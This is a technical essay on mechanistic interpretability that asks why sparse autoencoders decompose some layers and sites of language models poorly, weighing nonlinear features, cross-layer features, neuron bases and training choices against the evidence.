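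A linear dictionary can still reconstruct a circle. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. With four latents in evenly spaced directions, it leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. With seven it leaves 6%, and with 28 it leaves 0.4%. If it can use two latents at once, the same four latents are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

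Curvature therefore increases the number of latents needed, but a dictionary with enough latents can still remove the resulting error. The more likely failure is that the SAE doesn't identify the curved structure. Seven latents, one per weekday, would rebuild seven points on a circle perfectly, but the reconstruction score wouldn't show that the network represents the weekdays as positions on one circle. Engels, Liao and colleagues discovered the circles by grouping SAE latents, so those SAEs must have rebuilt them at least roughly.

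Errors that persist as SAEs grow are better evidence for something nonlinear. Engels, Smith and Tegmark called this unexplained variance "dark matter". They fitted a linear map from activations to SAE errors, which predicted about half of the error. Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones.

The predictable half is what one would expect if the SAE had not learned some ordinary features. For example, if an activation is $(a, b)$ and the dictionary contains only the first direction, the error is $(0, b)$, which is a linear function of the activation. The other half seems to be different, because it contained fewer features still to be learned and SAEs trained on it did worse. It still accounted for a roughly proportional share of the rise in the model's loss.

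The SAE's sparsity can produce that half even without curved features. For example, the dictionary might contain both directions, but the SAE might drop the second latent whenever $b$ is below 1. If $b$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the error is $b$ for half of the activations and zero for the rest. The best linear prediction then accounts for only 20% of the error's variance, even though the underlying feature is straight.

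Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested part of this alternative by replacing the encoder with a slower search for a better code at the same sparsity. The nonlinear error fell only slightly, so poor encoding isn't the main cause. But any code with a limited number of latents must drop weak features. Nonlinear features could explain why middle layers are harder to decompose only if the share of error that remains despite a larger dictionary and a higher L0 peaks in those layers.

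### Features spread over several layers

Engels, Smith and Tegmark reduced the nonlinear error more by adding a linear transformation of an earlier layer's SAE output than by searching for a better code. This result and the ReSAE results on predicting later layers from earlier ones suggest that part of the difficulty comes from analysing each layer separately.

In cross-layer superposition, which He and colleagues proposed, each layer can contribute too little of a feature to justify a latent in a single-layer SAE. If ten MLPs each add 0.1 of a feature's full strength, omitting the feature adds a squared error of 0.01 at each layer. With a penalty of 0.09 per active latent, each single-layer SAE has a lower loss without the latent. A dictionary that covers all ten layers incurs the penalty once and removes a total squared error of 0.1, so using the latent lowers its loss.

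A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers with one set of latents. In the version that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma 3, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. This "weak causality" prevents a latent from using later layers to reconstruct earlier ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input to one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones.

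Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders are computationally demanding because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues limited their crosscoders to four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

One study compared cross-layer and single-layer transcoders by tracing which latents influenced Gemma 3 1B's next token. On the prompt it shows, where the model has to complete an abbreviation, the cross-layer transcoder needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the total influence. Part of that advantage comes from how latents are counted. A feature that appears in six layers takes six latents in single-layer transcoders but only one in a cross-layer transcoder, even if all six are easy to find.

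The crosscoder's initialization is also evidence against the idea that features are too faint to find in one layer. The researchers first tried initializing it with the combined latents of separate single-layer SAEs, but these included many near-duplicates from different layers, which they had to filter out. So concepts recur across layers, but single-layer SAEs had already found them. The trained crosscoder's directions also stayed fairly similar to their initial values, although training that starts from single-layer latents may naturally stay near them.

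The roughly equal FVUs at the three sites in Gemma also count against this explanation, which predicts better scores for the residual stream. In Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE, a given latent was usually active at only one layer for any one token, which further limits how much the explanation can account for.

### Transcoders and skip connections

An SAE trained on an MLP's output doesn't model how the MLP computed that output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that the SAE's latents are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. This makes it hard to trace a latent back to what caused it. A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the whole MLP: it takes the MLP's input, activates a few latents and predicts the MLP's output from them. If attention patterns are held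 fixed, one transcoder latent affects another in a later layer through a purely linear path.

McDougall and colleagues added a skip connection, a learned matrix that carries the input straight to the predicted output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

This lowered FVU at a given L0 for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

This is probably because MLPs behave partly like linear maps. Suppose an MLP detects a few specific patterns and also rotates its entire input slightly. The rotation changes every dimension on every token, so a sparse code would need many latents to reproduce it, while the skip connection can reproduce it without any. Some of the variance that SAEs miss at MLP outputs may therefore be dense and linear rather than made up of overlapping features.

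However, a lower FVU here doesn't mean that more of the MLP has been decomposed. $W_{skip}$ is a dense matrix, so it takes the linear part out of the sparse code without explaining that part.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

An MLP already comes with a dictionary of its own. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. With $a_i$ as the activation and $w_i$ as the vector, the output (apart from any bias or later normalisation) is

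$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

Keeping every neuron rebuilds $y$ exactly. Neurons are a good alternative to SAE latents if each neuron has a recognisable meaning and only a few matter for any one token.

Cammarata argues for the first condition. A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In Qwen3-32B, 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. On this account, many neurons that look like random mixtures started with one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata also retrained the vision network InceptionV1 with architectural changes but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%.

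Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The two figures measure different things. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the 1.7% were 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the explanation poorly predicts how strongly it activates. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi also warns against reading the jump from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

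In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what a neuron contributes to the output, using the Jacobian lens to read its vector. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

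That finding concerns only what a neuron does at any one time, so a neuron could serve one purpose in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes without contradicting it. The finding does show that a neuron's contribution to a particular token is usually readable. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is evidence against the idea that each layer uses its own code.

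Neurons do less well on the second condition, sparsity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They could also use short descriptions of neurons to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would be active in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

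The remaining 7.8% is still 320 neurons per layer, and the test did not alter one expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The largest model has 21,504 neurons in each MLP, so it needs about 4,600 per layer, whereas the SAEs for the same MLP outputs use 10 or 100 latents.

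That comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage. Their test removes activations in every layer together, while SAE scores usually come from replacing one site at a time, and nobody has required those SAEs to meet the 2.9% limit in all layers. The neuron test also ranks neurons by activation strength without accounting for the length of $w_i$, so a better ranking might need fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse as SAE latents on a narrower task, tracing the circuits behind particular behaviours. A few neurons can be enough for one behaviour while thousands contribute to the rest of the prediction.

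These results suggest that SAEs may score poorly at MLP outputs in the middle of Qwen3-4B because many understandable parts are active at once, even if none of them are entangled. Suppose 300 neurons with nearly perpendicular vectors contribute equally to an output. An SAE with 80 active latents, each matching one neuron, would explain only 27% of the variance, even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A real SAE should do better, because contributions are uneven and one latent can represent a group of neurons that are active together, but its score could still be low. Rebuilding each output from its 80 largest neuron contributions and comparing the FVU with the SAE's would show whether neurons or SAE latents suit that site better.

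Not every network has such good neurons. In AlexNet, principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons, according to *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that the late layers of older vision architectures were messy for fixable reasons. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so even readable neurons may not be the best units for every task.

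The neuron results don't extend to the other two sites. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly treats the two ideas in its title separately, because each neuron could have a single meaning while the residual stream stores far more features than it has dimensions. Attention outputs and recurrent states have no neurons, and the form of the write hasn't explained the results for recurrent states either.

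### The training recipe

Some sites may look difficult only because the training settings suit them poorly. McDougall and colleagues, for example, used one learning rate for every SAE in Gemma Scope 2. Raw activation lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between sites, so to make a single rate workable, they divided the activations at each site by a constant that made the average squared length 1.

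This equalises the average squared length but not the lengths of individual activations. If one token in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others, the average squared length is about 11 times that of an ordinary token, so after scaling, an ordinary token has a squared length of only about 0.09. Errors on ordinary tokens then count about one-eleventh as much during training as they would without the outlier. McDougall and colleagues set a target for L0, which stops the code from also becoming sparser but doesn't restore the lost weight. Outliers account for most of the variance in the middle layers of many models, so using the same training recipe for every layer could make those layers in particular look hard to decompose.

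A good part of the difficulty in decomposing Qwen-2.5-7B's activations came from the SAE's training objective. The most direct evidence is that Delisle and Tan's SAE, which was trained on whitened activations, had a content error more than a third lower than a standard SAE's.

Dead latents matter less than their number suggests. When Wang and colleagues eliminated nearly all of them at an attention output, reconstruction improved only slightly. Training every layer on the same number of tokens can't explain the advantage of early layers, because it disadvantages the early layers of GPT-2 Small.

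Penalties on very common latents could also make some sites harder to decompose. In Gemma Scope 2, such a penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the latents easier to interpret, but some information, such as position in the text, is present on most tokens. That information then has to be divided among several rarer latents or left in the reconstruction error.

The usual objective has another weakness, which is that it ignores what the model does with the activation. End-to-end training adds the model's output to the objective. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs in a short final phase of training, with the loss

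$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The training step treats $\alpha$ as a constant, so only the relative change in each term matters. When $\beta$ is 1, a 1% fall in KL counts as much as a 1% fall in squared error. A change that cuts KL by 10% but raises squared error by 5% would therefore be an improvement when $\beta$ is 1, but not when it is 0.25.

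Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short phase of this kind closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. So a substantial part of the delta loss at a given L0 can come from the training objective. Squared error may get worse at the same time, so a site can become easier to decompose by one measure and harder by the other. The lower loss also doesn't prove that the features are better, because an SAE could learn to produce the right predictions in a way that the original model doesn't.

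The Jacobian lens experiments show why squared error can miss a small part of an activation that strongly affects a model's answer. The researchers split the activation for a concept into a part built from 16 lens directions, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped in another item at every token position before it answered. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. An SAE trained on squared error would reduce its loss more by copying the remainder slightly better than by preserving the part that the model reports.

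Delta loss on ordinary text might not reveal damage to the model's reasoning. Removing the strongest lens directions badly reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions that need two reasoning steps, but changed its next-token predictions much less at most positions in ordinary documents. Also testing SAEs on two-step questions would help show whether middle layers are harder to decompose in a way that affects reasoning.

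### Explanations against observations

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment measured or changed the proposed cause. "Fits" means only that we would expect the observation if the explanation were correct.

| Explanation | Early layers are usually easiest | The middle is hardest in some models | Middle-layer MLP outputs are hard in Qwen3-4B | Larger SAEs fail on the same contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
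| More features active at once | Partly tested: more latents close most of the gap in Gemma 2 2B | Fits | Fits | Fits if the missing features are weak |
| Higher intrinsic dimension | Fits | Fits, but the peak is more widespread than the difficulty | No clear prediction | Fits |
| Curved or other nonlinear features | Fits only if they are rarer there | Fits only if they are concentrated there | Fits only if they are concentrated there | Tested: about half of the error is nonlinear, but sparsity could cause it |
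| Features spread over layers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits | Partly tested: information from earlier layers reduces the error |
| Wrong units | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Fits; tested only in Gemma 3, where skip connections lowered transcoder error | No clear prediction |
| Training recipe | Conflicts: early layers need more training in GPT-2 Small | Fits where outliers are strongest; whitening tested in Qwen-2.5-7B | Fits | Partly tested: a better search for the code helps only slightly |
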